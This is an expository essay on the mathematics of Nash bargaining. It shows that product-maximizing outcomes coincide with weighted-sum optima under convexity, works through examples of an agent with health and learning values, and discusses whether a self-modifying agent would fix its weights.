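# Nash bargaining outcomes as weighted sums, and whether a self-modifying agent would fix the weights

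## What does it mean to combine values by a product or by a weighted sum?

The Nash bargaining solution is a rule for choosing one outcome when several parties want different things. John Nash proposed it for two people in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). The rule is to calculate how much each party would gain from an outcome compared with having no agreement, multiply those gains, and choose the outcome with the largest product. A more familiar rule is to multiply each party's utility by a weight, add the results, and choose the outcome with the largest weighted sum. Both rules come from the study of people who bargain or share a society, but a single agent that cares about several things could also use either one to choose actions that take them all into account.

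An agent with two values might choose the outcome that maximizes their product. If it can randomize between its options, that outcome also maximizes a weighted sum of the two values, for some choice of weights. An observer therefore couldn't tell from a single decision whether the agent multiplies its values or adds them. But the weights depend on the options, so a new set of options may need new weights. An agent that can rewrite its own decision procedure might fix one set of weights permanently, or it might keep recomputing them. The mathematical link between products and weighted sums, which Matveenko's *Bargaining powers, a surface of weights* traces to the game theorist Lloyd Shapley in 1969, doesn't determine which the agent would do.

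### Utility, lotteries and the feasible set

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. If the agent only ranked outcomes that were sure to happen, any numbers in the right order would do. When the agent also ranks lotteries, the relative sizes of the differences between the numbers matter too. A lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each. In Nash's example, a coin toss decides whether a man gets a Buick or a Cadillac.

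John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that if choices among lotteries meet four conditions, they can be described by a utility function whose value for any lottery is the probability-weighted average of its values for the outcomes. The chooser must be able to compare any two lotteries, and the comparisons must not run in circles. If A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C must be exactly as good as B, which rules out infinitely large gaps in value. The fourth condition, the independence axiom, is that if A is better than B, then a 30% chance of A with C otherwise is better than a 30% chance of B with C otherwise, and likewise for every other probability above zero and every C. A VNM agent meets all four conditions, and so acts to maximize the expectation of one fixed utility function. Because it values a lottery at the weighted average value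 of the outcomes, it never strictly prefers a lottery to every outcome the lottery might deliver.

The utility function is unique only up to its scale and zero point. If *u* represents the agent's preferences, then so does *au* + *b* for any positive *a* and any *b*. So if the first value goes up by 3 and the second by 2, we can't tell from those numbers which gained more.

For example, an agent that values health and learning might have to decide what to build on an empty lot. It can build a clinic, a library, or a shared building with a little of each. If there is no compromise between the two values, the lot stays empty. The table gives the utility of each option under each value, and includes a lottery that matters later.

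| Option | Health | Learning | Product of gains | Sum with weights 1 and 1 | Sum with weights 1 and 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Empty lot | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clinic | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Shared building | 4 | 3 | 12 | 7 | 10 |
| Library | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Lottery: 5/6 shared building, 1/6 clinic | 5 | 2.5 | 12.5 | 7.5 | 10 |

The feasible set contains every pair of utility levels that the options, or lotteries over them, can produce. Plotted with health on one axis and learning on the other, it is a four-sided figure whose corners are the first four rows of the table. The figure is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, because a lottery between two options gives a point on the line between them. Nash also assumed that the set is bounded and includes its edges, which ensures that a largest product exists.

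The disagreement point is the pair of utilities that results if there is no compromise, here (0, 0). A value's gain is its utility minus its utility at the disagreement point. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no value's utility can be raised without lowering another's. Choosing between the clinic and the library with a fair coin gives expected utilities of (5, 2). This is not Pareto optimal, because the lottery in the last row keeps health at 5 and raises learning to 2.5.

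### The two rules

Write *u*₁ and *u*₂ for the two utilities and *d*₁ and *d*₂ for their levels at the disagreement point. The Nash product is

(*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂),

and the rule is to maximize it over the feasible points where neither gain is negative. The weighted sum is

*w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂,

with the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ as given numbers.

In the example, the product is largest at the lottery in the last row. With weights 1 and 1, the sum is largest at the clinic. With weights 1 and 2, the clinic, the shared building and every lottery between them tie for the largest sum, 10. So the lottery that maximizes the product also maximizes one weighted sum, as the general result requires, but that sum alone would not lead the agent to choose it over the other tied outcomes.

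Maximizing the Nash product is the same as maximizing the sum of the logarithms of the gains, since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. But a sum of logarithms differs from a weighted sum of the utilities themselves. With logarithms, a rise in a gain from 1 to 2 counts as much as a rise from 4 to 8, whereas in a weighted sum every extra unit of a value's utility counts the same however much that value already has.

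Three versions of the product rule are easy to confuse, and they differ in what the agent multiplies. An agent that acts repeatedly could maximize the product separately at each decision, over the feasible set it faces there (its menu). Or it could choose a policy, a plan for what to do in every situation it foresees, that maximizes the product of the gains in expected utility that the whole policy brings to each value. In both of these versions the agent averages over chance before it multiplies, as Nash did. In the third version, it multiplies the gains within each final outcome and then takes the expectation of the result. This changes the answer even in the small example. The lottery leads to the shared building (product 12) five times in six and to the clinic (product 0) once in six, so its expected product is 10, and the agent would do better to put up the shared building for certain.

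### Why a product? Nash's axioms

Multiplying gains looks like an arbitrary thing to do. Nash's justification was to write down conditions that any reasonable solution should meet and to prove that only the product meets them all. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, gives the list in a clean form, with one condition explicit that Nash had built into his set-up:

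- Pareto optimality: the solution never leaves an improvement for everyone unused.
- Symmetry: if swapping the two parties leaves the feasible set unchanged, both gain the same amount.
- Independence of scale: multiplying one party's utilities by a positive constant changes the numbers but not the outcome behind them.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some options drop out and the old solution is still available, it remains the solution.

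Nash's proof takes the product optimum and rescales both utilities so that each party's gain there is 1. The whole feasible set then lies on or below the line where the rescaled gains add up to 2, and this total is a weighted sum of the original gains. (In the example, dividing health by 5 and learning by 2.5 turns the clinic into (2, 0), the shared building into (0.8, 1.2) and the library into (0, 1.6), with sums of 2, 2 and 1.6.) The proof next encloses the set in a large symmetric square with one side on that line. If the square were the feasible set, symmetry and Pareto optimality would require the point (1, 1). Cutting the square back to the real feasible set removes only options that nobody chose, so (1, 1) remains the solution, and undoing the rescaling doesn't change which outcome is selected.

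The fourth axiom is the most controversial. Nash argued that if two people would agree on a fair bargain from a wide range of possibilities, they should be willing to agree in advance to ignore some of the bargains they would not have struck. A critic can reply that unused options still give a party leverage, because a party with many options in its favour can offer to give them up in return for something. Under Nash's axiom, losing all of those unused options would not worsen that party's outcome.

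Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, showed that a different set of four axioms also leads to a unique solution, which differs from Nash's. Their rule gives each party the same fraction of the largest gain it could have had. For the empty lot, that fraction is five ninths, which gives about 5.6 for health and 2.2 for learning. If the library is removed from the list, the most that learning could gain falls from 4 to 3. The Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome then shifts to about 6.3 and 1.9, even though nobody was going to build a library on its own, while the product optimum stays at 5 and 2.5. So the case for the product depends on whether it is right to ignore options like the library.

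Pareto optimality, however, is dispensable. Roth proved that the product is still the only solution if we instead require each party to end up strictly better off than at the disagreement point. Suppose a rule chose a wasteful outcome *z* when a better one, *t*, was available. Shrinking the two utility scales until *t* lands where *z* was gives a feasible set that fits inside the old one (Roth first fills in all the points below the frontier to ensure this) and still contains *z*. By the fourth axiom, *z* must again be the solution. But by independence of scale, the solution must have shrunk along with everything else to a point other than *z*, which is a contradiction.

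### Unequal powers

Symmetry treats the parties as equals. If one drops it, the remaining axioms allow a whole family of solutions, which maximize

(*u*₁ − *d*₁)^*α* × (*u*₂ − *d*₂)^(1−*α*)

for some fixed number *α* between 0 and 1. These exponents are the powers. With more than two parties each gain has its own power. Anbarci and Sun (2012), in *Asymmetric Nash Bargaining Solutions*, credit the idea to John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten in 1972, and a simpler derivation to Kalai (1977), in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*.

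Kalai's paper also shows that these unequal solutions come from applying the ordinary, symmetric solution to replicated parties, so powers of 0.7 and 0.3 amount to seven copies of one party and three of the other, all bargaining as equals. Anbarci and Sun's characterization suggests reading the powers through a comparison with random dictatorship. A party with power 0.7 always does at least as well as it would if a draw made it dictator with probability 0.7 and the other party dictator otherwise. If health has power 0.7 in the example, the best outcome is a fair coin toss between the clinic and the shared building, worth 7 to health and 1.5 to the other party. The random dictatorship would have given them 7 and 1.2.

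Powers and weights are easy to confuse. The powers are set in advance as part of the rule, while the weights that match a product optimum also depend on the shape of the feasible set. For example, the lottery worth (5, 2.5) and the coin toss worth (7, 1.5) come from different powers, but the same weights, 1 and 2, support both because they lie on the same straight edge of the feasible set.

### Harsanyi's case for the sum

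Harsanyi also supplied the best-known argument for adding, in 1955, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. His question was how a society's preferences should relate to those of its members. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states the theorem with three premises:

1. Each individual's ranking of lotteries satisfies the VNM axioms.
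2. The collective ranking of lotteries satisfies them too.
3. The collective respects unanimity. If every individual finds lottery A at least as good as lottery B, then so does the collective, and if at least one of them also strictly prefers A, the collective strictly prefers A.

It follows that the collective ranks lotteries by the expectation of a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, with positive weights. Greaves writes the sum without weights but leaves the scale of each individual's utility function open, which is equivalent. According to *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Harsanyi's own third premise was that if every individual is indifferent between two lotteries, the collective must be as well. That is enough for a weighted sum, but it allows zero or negative weights.

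By the third premise, two lotteries that give every individual the same expected utility are equally good for the collective, so the collective's utility can depend only on those expected utilities. By the first two premises, the utility of a mixture of lotteries, for each individual and for the collective, is the probability-weighted average of the lotteries' utilities. The collective's utility must therefore be a linear function of the individuals' utilities, which is why the theorem gives a weighted sum, up to an added constant.

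Harsanyi's critics, including Amartya Sen and John Weymark, accept the mathematics but dispute whether VNM utility measures well-being, and therefore whether the theorem supports utilitarianism. The form of the theorem's conclusion matters more here than that dispute. The same weights apply to every lottery over the outcomes, and they don't depend on which options are available or on the disagreement point.

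The product maximizer in the example breaks the second premise. It ranks the lottery (12.5) above both of the lottery's possible outcomes, the shared building (12) and the clinic (0), which no VNM agent does. The independence axiom that rules this out is about mixing options with a third, unlike Nash's similarly named independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is about removing options. Whether a single agent with several values has any reason to accept Harsanyi's second premise is also disputed.

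### Why anyone would still use the product

The main attraction of the product is that it needs no common unit. Suppose we record learning on a scale ten times finer, so that the shared building scores 30 on learning and the library 40. The agent's preferences haven't changed, but if it adds with equal weights, it now switches from the clinic to the library. The product optimum is the same lottery as before, because multiplying every product by ten doesn't change their order. An agent that adds could compensate by dividing the weight on learning by ten, but that presupposes a correct original weight, which preferences alone don't supply.

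The same problem appears in Nash's own example, in which Bill and Jack barter nine small goods. The product of their gains is largest when Bill trades a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. Bill then gains 12 and Jack gains 5. If Bill kept the ball, they would gain 14 and 4, which would raise the total from 17 to 18 but lower the product from 60 to 56. Nash remarks that the utility functions in his table are arbitrary, so the extra point in the total means nothing.

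The mathematician Scott Garrabrant (2022), in *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism*, argues for the product because it doesn't require a choice of scale for each person's utility. He calls the post "mostly propaganda for the Nash Bargaining solution". Adding up people's utilities, he argues, requires knowing both how much each person counts and how to scale each person's utility, and he finds less basis for choosing the scales. A bad choice of scale produces a "utility monster". In his example, Cookie Monster gets so much utility from every cookie that maximizing the sum would mean devoting nearly everything to cookies. The product still requires a decision about how much each person counts, which the powers express.

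Maximizing the product also never leaves a party with nothing when everyone could have something. If one gain is zero, the product is zero, so any outcome with a positive gain for everyone has a higher product. Maximizing a weighted sum doesn't guarantee this, and with equal weights it led to the clinic and nothing for learning.

But the product needs a disagreement point, and a weighted sum doesn't. Adding a constant to one party's utilities raises every weighted sum by the same amount, so the choice stays the same. The product's choice depends on where zero is. Suppose the lot already has a first-aid post, worth 2 to health, that will stay open if nothing gets built. Every building is worth the same as before, but the gains for health are now measured from 2 instead of 0, so the best outcome moves from (5, 2.5) to (6, 2).

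Nash wrote for two individuals, both highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's tastes. Harsanyi wrote about societies, and Garrabrant's parties are also people. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, an online essay, comes closer to the design of a single agent because it considers an AI that acts for many people, but the utilities it adds up are still those of the people. Treating the several values of one agent as the parties is a further step. It requires each value to have its own VNM preferences, and someone has to stipulate the powers. When people bargain, the disagreement point is usually a fact about the world, namely what each of them has if the talks fail. It is harder to set for values such as health and learning, because there is no obvious answer to what happens without an agreement, yet the agent's choice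 depends on it, as the first-aid post shows.

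## Why is every Nash bargaining outcome also the best outcome of some weighted sum?

Once the disagreement point and the powers are settled, we can simplify by working with gains alone. Let *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ be the gains of an agent's *n* values, and let *p* be the feasible point with the largest product of gains, where the gains are *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ. If the powers are equal, *p* also maximizes the weighted sum in which each value's weight is 1 divided by its gain at *p*. For the empty lot, the best lottery gave health a gain of 5 and learning a gain of 2.5, so the weights are 1/5 and 1/2.5. Only their ratio matters, so we can multiply both by 5 to get 1 and 2, the weights that produced the tie at 10 in the table.

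### The proof

The proof assumes that the feasible set is convex and contains at least one point where every value gains something. The largest product of gains is therefore positive, so every gain at *p* is positive and has a logarithm. Since *p* maximizes the product, it also maximizes the sum of the logarithms, log *x*₁ + … + log *x*ₙ.

Take any other feasible point *x*, and consider a lottery that leads to *x* with a small probability *t* and to *p* otherwise. Convexity makes the result of this lottery feasible. It changes the first gain from *p*₁ to *p*₁ + *t*(*x*₁ − *p*₁), and likewise for the others. The logarithm has slope 1/*p*₁ at *p*₁, so for small *t* the sum of the logarithms changes by about

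*t* × [(*x*₁ − *p*₁)/*p*₁ + … + (*x*ₙ − *p*ₙ)/*p*ₙ].

If the bracket were positive, a small enough *t* would push the sum of the logarithms above its maximum, which is impossible. So the bracket is at most zero. Each fraction in it equals *x*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ − 1, which means that

*x*₁/*p*₁ + … + *x*ₙ/*p*ₙ ≤ *n*.

At *p*, every term on the left is 1, so the total is exactly *n*. Therefore, with weights 1/*p*₁, …, 1/*p*ₙ, no feasible point has a larger weighted sum than *p*.

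The bracket is a total of percentage changes, which helps show why convexity matters. Suppose a move from *p* would double one gain and cut the other by 60%. The percentages add up to plus 40, but the move lowers the product, because 2 × 0.4 is 0.8. An agent that can randomize can instead make the move with probability 1/10, which raises the first expected gain by 10% and cuts the second by 6%. That multiplies the product by 1.1 × 0.94, or about 1.03, so *p* did not maximize the product. In a convex set, any move with a positive total can be scaled down until it raises the product, but without convexity the smaller move may not be available.

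The argument also covers points where some value would end up below the disagreement point. Nash's rule doesn't allow the agent to choose such a point, but giving it a tiny probability leaves every gain positive, so the agent could still choose the lottery in the proof instead of *p*. The result is the same whether the agent adds gains or utilities, because the two weighted sums differ by a constant. The proof requires only that the points are expected gains and form a convex set, so it applies both to the menu at one decision and to the expected gains from whole policies.

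With unequal powers *α*₁, …, *α*ₙ, the bargaining outcome maximizes *α*₁ log *x*₁ + … + *α*ₙ log *x*ₙ, and the same steps give the weights *α*₁/*p*₁, …, *α*ₙ/*p*ₙ. When health had power 0.7 and learning 0.3, the best outcome was worth 7 to health and 1.5 to learning, so the weights are 0.1 and 0.2, again a ratio of 1 to 2.

### A curved frontier

A curved frontier shows the result more clearly than the empty lot's, which is made of straight edges. Suppose the agent can reach any non-negative gains *x* and *y* with *y* ≤ 12 − *x*². As the agent moves along the frontier from (0, 12), the first unit of *x* lowers *y* by one unit, the second by three, and the third by five.

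Along the frontier the product is *x*(12 − *x*²), which is largest at *x* = 2, where *y* = 8. The formula gives weights of 1/2 and 1/8, a ratio of 4 to 1. On the frontier, the weighted sum 4*x* + *y* equals 16 − (*x* − 2)², so it is 16 at the Nash point and smaller everywhere else.

| Point | Product | *x* + *y* | 4*x* + *y* | Smaller of 4*x* and *y* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0.5, 11.75) | 5.875 | 12.25 | 13.75 | 2 |
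| (1, 11) | 11 | 12 | 15 | 4 |
| (2, 8) | 16 | 10 | 16 | 8 |
| (3, 3) | 9 | 6 | 15 | 3 |

(It is a coincidence that the product at (2, 8) is also 16.)

The weights describe the rate at which the agent can exchange one gain for the other near its chosen point. Moving from *x* = 2 to *x* = 2.1 reduces *y* by 0.41, a little over 4 units of *y* for each unit of *x*. If the ratio of the weights differed from this exchange rate, the agent could raise the weighted sum by moving along the frontier.

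When two parties have equal powers, the Nash point is also the midpoint of the tangent line's segment between the axes. The line 4*x* + *y* = 16 touches the frontier at (2, 8), halfway between its endpoints at (4, 0) and (0, 16). Matveenko, in *Bargaining Powers, a Surface of Weights, and Implementation of the Nash Bargaining*, proves that this holds for any smooth, strictly curved frontier. With unequal powers, the point divides the segment in proportion to those powers. For example, with powers of 6/7 for *x* and 1/7 for *y*, the product is largest at (3, 3), and the formula gives weights of 6 to 1. The tangent line is then 6*x* + *y* = 21, and (3, 3) is one seventh of the way from (3.5, 0) to (0, 21).

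### Weights that make an outcome both efficient and equal

The weights 4 and 1, which make the Nash point best for the weighted sum, also make the two weighted gains equal there. The last column of the table shows that both are 8. The weighted gains are always equal at the Nash point because each weight is proportional to 1/*p*ᵢ. At any other point on the frontier, the smaller weighted gain is no larger than it is at the Nash point.

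Weights were first studied in bargaining theory through this double property. Matveenko credits Harsanyi and Shapley with introducing weights that are determined by the solution rather than chosen beforehand. In *A simplified bargaining model for the n-person cooperative game* (1963), Harsanyi extended Nash's two-person theory to many players. In *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games* (written in 1967, published in 1969), Shapley started from the observation that negotiators compare utilities sometimes to find the largest total and sometimes to divide it fairly. He proposed that an outcome is acceptable as the value of a game only if a single set of scaling factors makes it both efficient and equitable. According to Matveenko, Menahem Yaari interpreted these two criteria in 1981 as utilitarian and egalitarian.

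For bargaining problems, only the Nash outcome passes Shapley's test. We already know that it passes. To show that no other point does, suppose a point passes with some set of weights, and rescale the utilities so that every gain at that point is 1 and the weights are equal. Since the point maximizes the sum, the gains at any other feasible point average at most 1. The logarithm curves downwards, so the average of the logarithms of several numbers is at most the logarithm of their average. If the gains at the other point are all positive, their logarithms therefore average at most log 1 = 0. At the original point the logarithms average exactly 0, so that point maximizes the sum of the logarithms and hence the product.

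Garrabrant reached the same characterization in 2022 by asking what someone would choose behind a veil of ignorance, not knowing which person they will be. A utilitarian maximizes the average utility, and an egalitarian maximizes the lowest. Both need a scale for each person's utility, and Garrabrant shows that for some choice of scales, both choose the same action. His proof sets the scales so that everyone has utility 1 at the Nash point. A number and its logarithm change at the same rate near 1, so if some other action had a higher average utility, shifting slightly towards it would also raise the average logarithm. The Nash point already maximizes the average logarithm, so no such action exists. This is the same proof as above, with the weights included in the scales.

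Garrabrant's post originally made a stronger uniqueness claim than he could defend. When Caspar Oesterheld asked in the comments whether he had shown that *only* the Nash outcome has this property, Garrabrant replied with a counterexample and edited the post. In the counterexample, three people have utilities *a*, *b* and *c*, where *a* can't exceed 1 and *b*² + *c*² can't exceed 1. With weights 0.1, 0.6 and 0.8, the point (1, 0.6, 0.8) has a weighted sum of 1.1, the largest possible. The weighted utilities are 0.1, 0.36 and 0.64, and no action can raise the lowest of them because *a* is already at its limit. So the point is both utilitarian and egalitarian in the weak sense of maximizing the minimum. But it isn't the Nash outcome, because its utilities have a product of 0.48, while the Nash outcome, with *b* and *c* both about 0.71, has a product of 0.5.

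Uniqueness returns if egalitarianism requires everyone to end up with the same weighted utility. Garrabrant's comment proves this in essentially the same way as the paragraph on Shapley's test. He also notes that the problem can't arise with only two people. Matveenko's version of the theorem avoids it for any number of people by assuming a strictly convex boundary, which rules out a flat limit like the one on *a*.

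The same weights can equalize the parties' weighted gains and also make the outcome maximize the weighted sum only if the parties have equal bargaining power. Matveenko proves that when their powers differ, each party's weight in the sum is its power multiplied by its equalizing weight. For example, at (3, 3) with powers of 6/7 and 1/7, the gains are already equal, so the equalizing weights are 1 to 1, but the sum needs weights of 6 to 1.

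### Finding the weights requires finding the outcome

The agent can't use the formula 1/*p*ᵢ to find the Nash outcome, because the formula contains that outcome. Hart (1994), in lecture notes on the solution that came out of Harsanyi's work, assumes that certain weights make the players' utilities comparable, solves the game on that assumption, and then requires those weights to be the right ones for the resulting solution. The answer is a fixed point, and it doesn't depend on the units used to measure anyone's utility, because a finer scale raises a gain and lowers its weight in proportion.

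Shapley drew a similar conclusion about comparing utilities between people. In *Utility comparison and the theory of games* (1988), a reprint of the same paper, he grants that such comparisons are generally considered an unsound basis for a theory, but argues that they properly enter as a "nonbasic, derivative concept". The same applies to one agent's values. With equal powers, a weight of 4 on *x* means that *y* gained four times as many units as *x* in the outcome that maximized the product. It doesn't mean that the agent regarded *x* as four times as important before it looked at its options.

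An agent could search for the fixed point by guessing some weights, finding the frontier point where the weighted gains are equal, taking new weights from the slope there, and repeating, but this converges only on some frontiers. On the frontier *y* = 12 − *x*², starting from weights of 2 to 1, the ratio moves to about 5.2, then 3.5, 4.3 and 3.9, and converges to 4. On a quarter circle, weights of 2 to 1 equalize at a point where the gains are in the ratio 1 to 2. The slope there gives weights of 1 to 2, and the next round returns to 2 to 1, so the process cycles without converging. Matveenko derives the condition for convergence near the solution, and in his example family of curves, only frontiers that bulge less than a circle meet it. Maximizing the product of the gains directly avoids the problem.

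### How far the product is from an ordinary sum

The theorem guarantees that *some* weighted sum agrees with the product, but not that the unweighted sum does. Rachmilevitch points out in *The Nash bargaining solution* (2023) that, for two parties, Shapley's result places the Nash point on the frontier between the point with the largest unweighted sum and the point with equal gains. In the table these are (0.5, 11.75) and (3, 3), and the Nash point, (2, 8), lies between them.

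Both of those points depend on the units. If we measure *y* in units ten times as large, the unweighted sum is largest at the end of the frontier where *x* is about 3.5 and *y* is zero, and the gains are equal where *x* is about 1.1. The two points have swapped sides, but the Nash point is still between them at *x* = 2.

Whether the Nash outcome is closer to the utilitarian or the egalitarian one depends on the case and on how one measures closeness. *The Nash solution is more utilitarian than egalitarian* (2015), also by Rachmilevitch, argues that it is closer to the utilitarian one. His 2023 paper uses a different measure, under which it can be closer to either. Suppose two people divide a pie, and their utilities are their shares raised to two different powers between 0 and 1. On the 2023 measure, the Nash division is closer to the utilitarian one if the exponents sum to less than 1, and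 closer to the egalitarian one if they sum to more.

With three parties, the Nash outcome need not lie between the outcome with the largest sum and the one with equal gains. In a simplified version of Rachmilevitch's counterexample, a whole pie is worth 10 to the first person, 4 to the second and 1 to the third, and a share of the pie is worth that share of its full value. The product of their gains is largest when each person gets a third of the pie. The second person then gains about 1.33, compared with nothing under the largest sum and about 0.74 under equal gains.

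### Every Pareto optimal point has supporting weights

A product maximizer always acts as if it were maximizing a weighted sum when the feasible set is convex, but so does any other agent that chooses a Pareto optimal point, whatever its reason for choosing it.

Let *q* be any Pareto optimal point, and consider all the points, feasible or not, where every value scores strictly higher than at *q*. With two values, these points fill the quadrant above and to the right of *q*. None of them is feasible, because *q* is Pareto optimal. The quadrant and the feasible set are both convex and don't overlap, so by a standard theorem of geometry some straight line separates them (with more than two values, a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent). The line has an equation of the form *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ = *c*. It passes through *q*, where the two regions meet, and it can't slope upwards, because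 it would then cut into the quadrant. So neither weight is negative, and *q* maximizes the weighted sum because the whole feasible set lies on or below the line.

For the empty lot, for example, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, an alternative to Nash's, gives about 5.6 for health and 2.2 for learning. This outcome lies on the same edge as the Nash outcome, so it also maximizes the weighted sum with weights 1 and 2.

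The proof by logarithms also gives a formula for the weights at the Nash outcome and shows that every weight is positive. Some Pareto optimal points are supported only by weights that include a zero. For example, the supporting line at (0, 12) on the curved frontier is horizontal, so the weight on *x* must be zero.

The converse weakens the theorem further. Suppose *q* has positive gains and maximizes a sum with weights *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ. Then *q* also maximizes a Nash product, provided that we choose the powers to suit it. The right powers are proportional to each value's weight times its gain:

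*α*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ*q*ᵢ / (*w*₁*q*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*q*ₙ).

The proof again compares the average of logarithms with the logarithm of the average. For any feasible *x* with positive gains,

*α*₁ log(*x*₁/*q*₁) + … + *α*ₙ log(*x*ₙ/*q*ₙ) ≤ log(*α*₁*x*₁/*q*₁ + … + *α*ₙ*x*ₙ/*q*ₙ).

With these powers, the bracket on the right is the weighted sum at *x* divided by the weighted sum at *q*. That ratio is at most 1, so its logarithm is at most zero, and the product at *x* is no larger than the product at *q*. If a weight is zero, the matching power is also zero, and other points may then tie with *q*.

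On the curved frontier, for instance, (1, 11) maximizes the sum with weights 2 and 1, so it also maximizes the product with powers 2/13 and 11/13. An outcome at a corner of the frontier is best for a range of weights and a range of powers. The shared building, worth (4, 3), maximizes the sum for every ratio of weights from 1:2 to 1:4, and it maximizes the product whenever health has a power between 0.25 and 0.4.

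Suppose an observer sees the agent choose (1, 11) but doesn't know its powers. The agent could be maximizing either a weighted sum or a Nash product, and the same would be true if it had chosen any other point on the frontier where both values gain. If the observer knows that the powers are equal, (1, 11) rules out the Nash product, which would have led to (2, 8). But an agent that has always maximized a sum with weights of 4 and 1 would also choose (2, 8), so the observer would need to see a choice from another menu to tell the two apart.

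### Ties

A Nash outcome maximizes some weighted sum, but other points may maximize the same sum. Suppose the two gains must satisfy *x* + *y* ≤ 10. Their product is largest at (5, 5), which maximizes a weighted sum only if the weights are equal. But with equal weights, every split of the 10 units has the same sum, including (10, 0), where the product is zero. Unequal weights put the maximum at (10, 0) or (0, 10), so no choice of weights makes (5, 5) the only maximum.

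The usual remedy is an assumption that rules the problem out. Pivato (2009), in *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution*, requires the feasible set to be strictly convex, meaning that its boundary has no straight edges, so that the sum has a single maximizer. Matveenko's theorem relies on a similar assumption. But for an agent with a finite number of options and lotteries over them, the frontier consists of corners and, if there is more than one, the straight edges between them. Suitable weights can select the Nash outcome uniquely if it is at a corner, but not if it is partway along an edge, as it is for the empty lot.

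This happens whenever the agent has to randomize to reach the Nash outcome. A lottery's weighted sum is the average of the weighted sums of its possible outcomes, so it can be the largest possible only if each of those outcomes has the same sum.

Ties also make the sum sensitive to small errors in the weights. With *x* + *y* ≤ 10, changing the weights from 1 and 1 to 1.01 and 1 moves the best outcome to (10, 0). On the curved frontier, the same one percent change, from 4 to 4.04, moves the best *x* only from 2 to 2.02. The agent could still use the sum if it broke ties by choosing the point where the weighted gains are equal. But that condition is the second half of Shapley's test, so with weights from the formula the agent would in effect be maximizing the product.

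### Without lotteries

The result can fail if the agent can't randomize and its options don't otherwise form a convex set. Suppose it has only three options, worth (10, 1), (1, 10) and (3.5, 3.5). Their products are 10, 10 and 12.25, so the agent chooses the third. An additive agent wouldn't choose it with any non-negative weights, unless both were zero. If the first weight is at least as large as the second, (10, 1) has a larger weighted sum than (3.5, 3.5), and otherwise (1, 10) does. The formula would give equal weights, and with both set to 1, the first two options score 11 and the third scores 7.

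The middle option is Pareto optimal among the three, but no weights make it the best. It lies in a dent between the other two, so there is no separating line. Pareto optimality therefore no longer guarantees supporting weights either. Choosing the middle option once is enough to show that the agent doesn't maximize a weighted sum.

If we allow lotteries, the dent disappears. A fair coin toss between the two extreme options is worth (5.5, 5.5), which has a product of 30.25 and is better for both values than (3.5, 3.5). It also has the highest equally weighted sum, tied with the two extreme options.

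When the feasible set is not convex, an outcome chosen by a rule that satisfies Nash's axioms need not maximize any weighted sum. In *On Iterated Nash Bargaining Solutions*, Qin, Tan and Wong (2023) study which rules satisfy the axioms and always select a single outcome, across families of bargaining problems that include such sets. These rules still maximize products with fixed powers, but may need several rounds. For example, if the only options are (10, 1) and (1, 10), they tie when the powers are equal, and maximizing a second product with different powers breaks the tie.

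But lotteries don't help if the agent multiplies the gains within each final outcome and then takes the expectation. For that agent, the fair coin toss is worth 10, because the product is 10 at either extreme, while the middle option, (3.5, 3.5), is worth 12.25. It would therefore choose the middle option, even though the coin toss's expected gains are higher for both values. No weighted sum with positive weights would favor that choice, because the coin toss has the larger sum whatever the weights are.

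## What happens to the weights when the options change?

A weighted sum that is largest at the same option as the product on one menu can be largest at a different option on the next. For example, an agent with two values and equal powers might maximize the product separately at each decision, always with the disagreement point at (0, 0). On its first menu it can reach any non-negative gains *x* and *y* with *x*² + *y*² ≤ 100, so the frontier is a quarter circle. The product is largest at (7.07, 7.07). Supporting weights are inversely proportional to the gains, so here they are 1 to 1.

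The second menu has the same options, but each now does twice as much for the first value. This doubles every product and leaves their order unchanged, so the agent takes the same option as before. That option is now worth (14.14, 7.07), and the supporting weights become 1 to 2.

If the agent had kept the weights 1 and 1, it would have moved to (17.89, 4.47), the point on the new frontier with the largest *x* + *y*.

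| Outcome on the second menu | *x* + *y* | *x* + 2*y* | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (14.14, 7.07) | 21.21 | 28.28 | 100 |
| (17.89, 4.47) | 22.36 | 26.83 | 80 |

With fixed weights, the agent shifts towards the first value because its options now do more for that value, and the second value drops from 7.07 to 4.47. An agent that maximizes the product keeps the second value at 7.07. The difference grows as the options favor the first value more. If each option did ten times as much for the first value, the product optimum would be (70.7, 7.07), but weights of 1 and 1 would lead to (99.5, 0.995), leaving the second value at about a seventh of its original level.

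### Changes of weight and changes of unit

A change of unit alone would produce the same numbers. Suppose the agent starts recording the first value in a unit half as large. Every option's score on that value doubles, the frontier stretches in the same way, and the supporting weights again become 1 to 2. But these weights represent the old trade-off, because two new units equal one old unit.

We can tell a real change from a change of unit by choosing one prize for each value, worth 10 units on the original scale, and checking how the agent trades chances of them. On the first menu, near its chosen point, the agent would give up a 1% chance of the first prize for a 1% chance of the second. If the options have really become twice as good for the first value, the first prize is still worth 10 units, and the agent would now give up a 2% chance of it for a 1% chance of the second. If only the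 unit has changed, the first prize scores 20, and the agent would still trade 1% for 1%.

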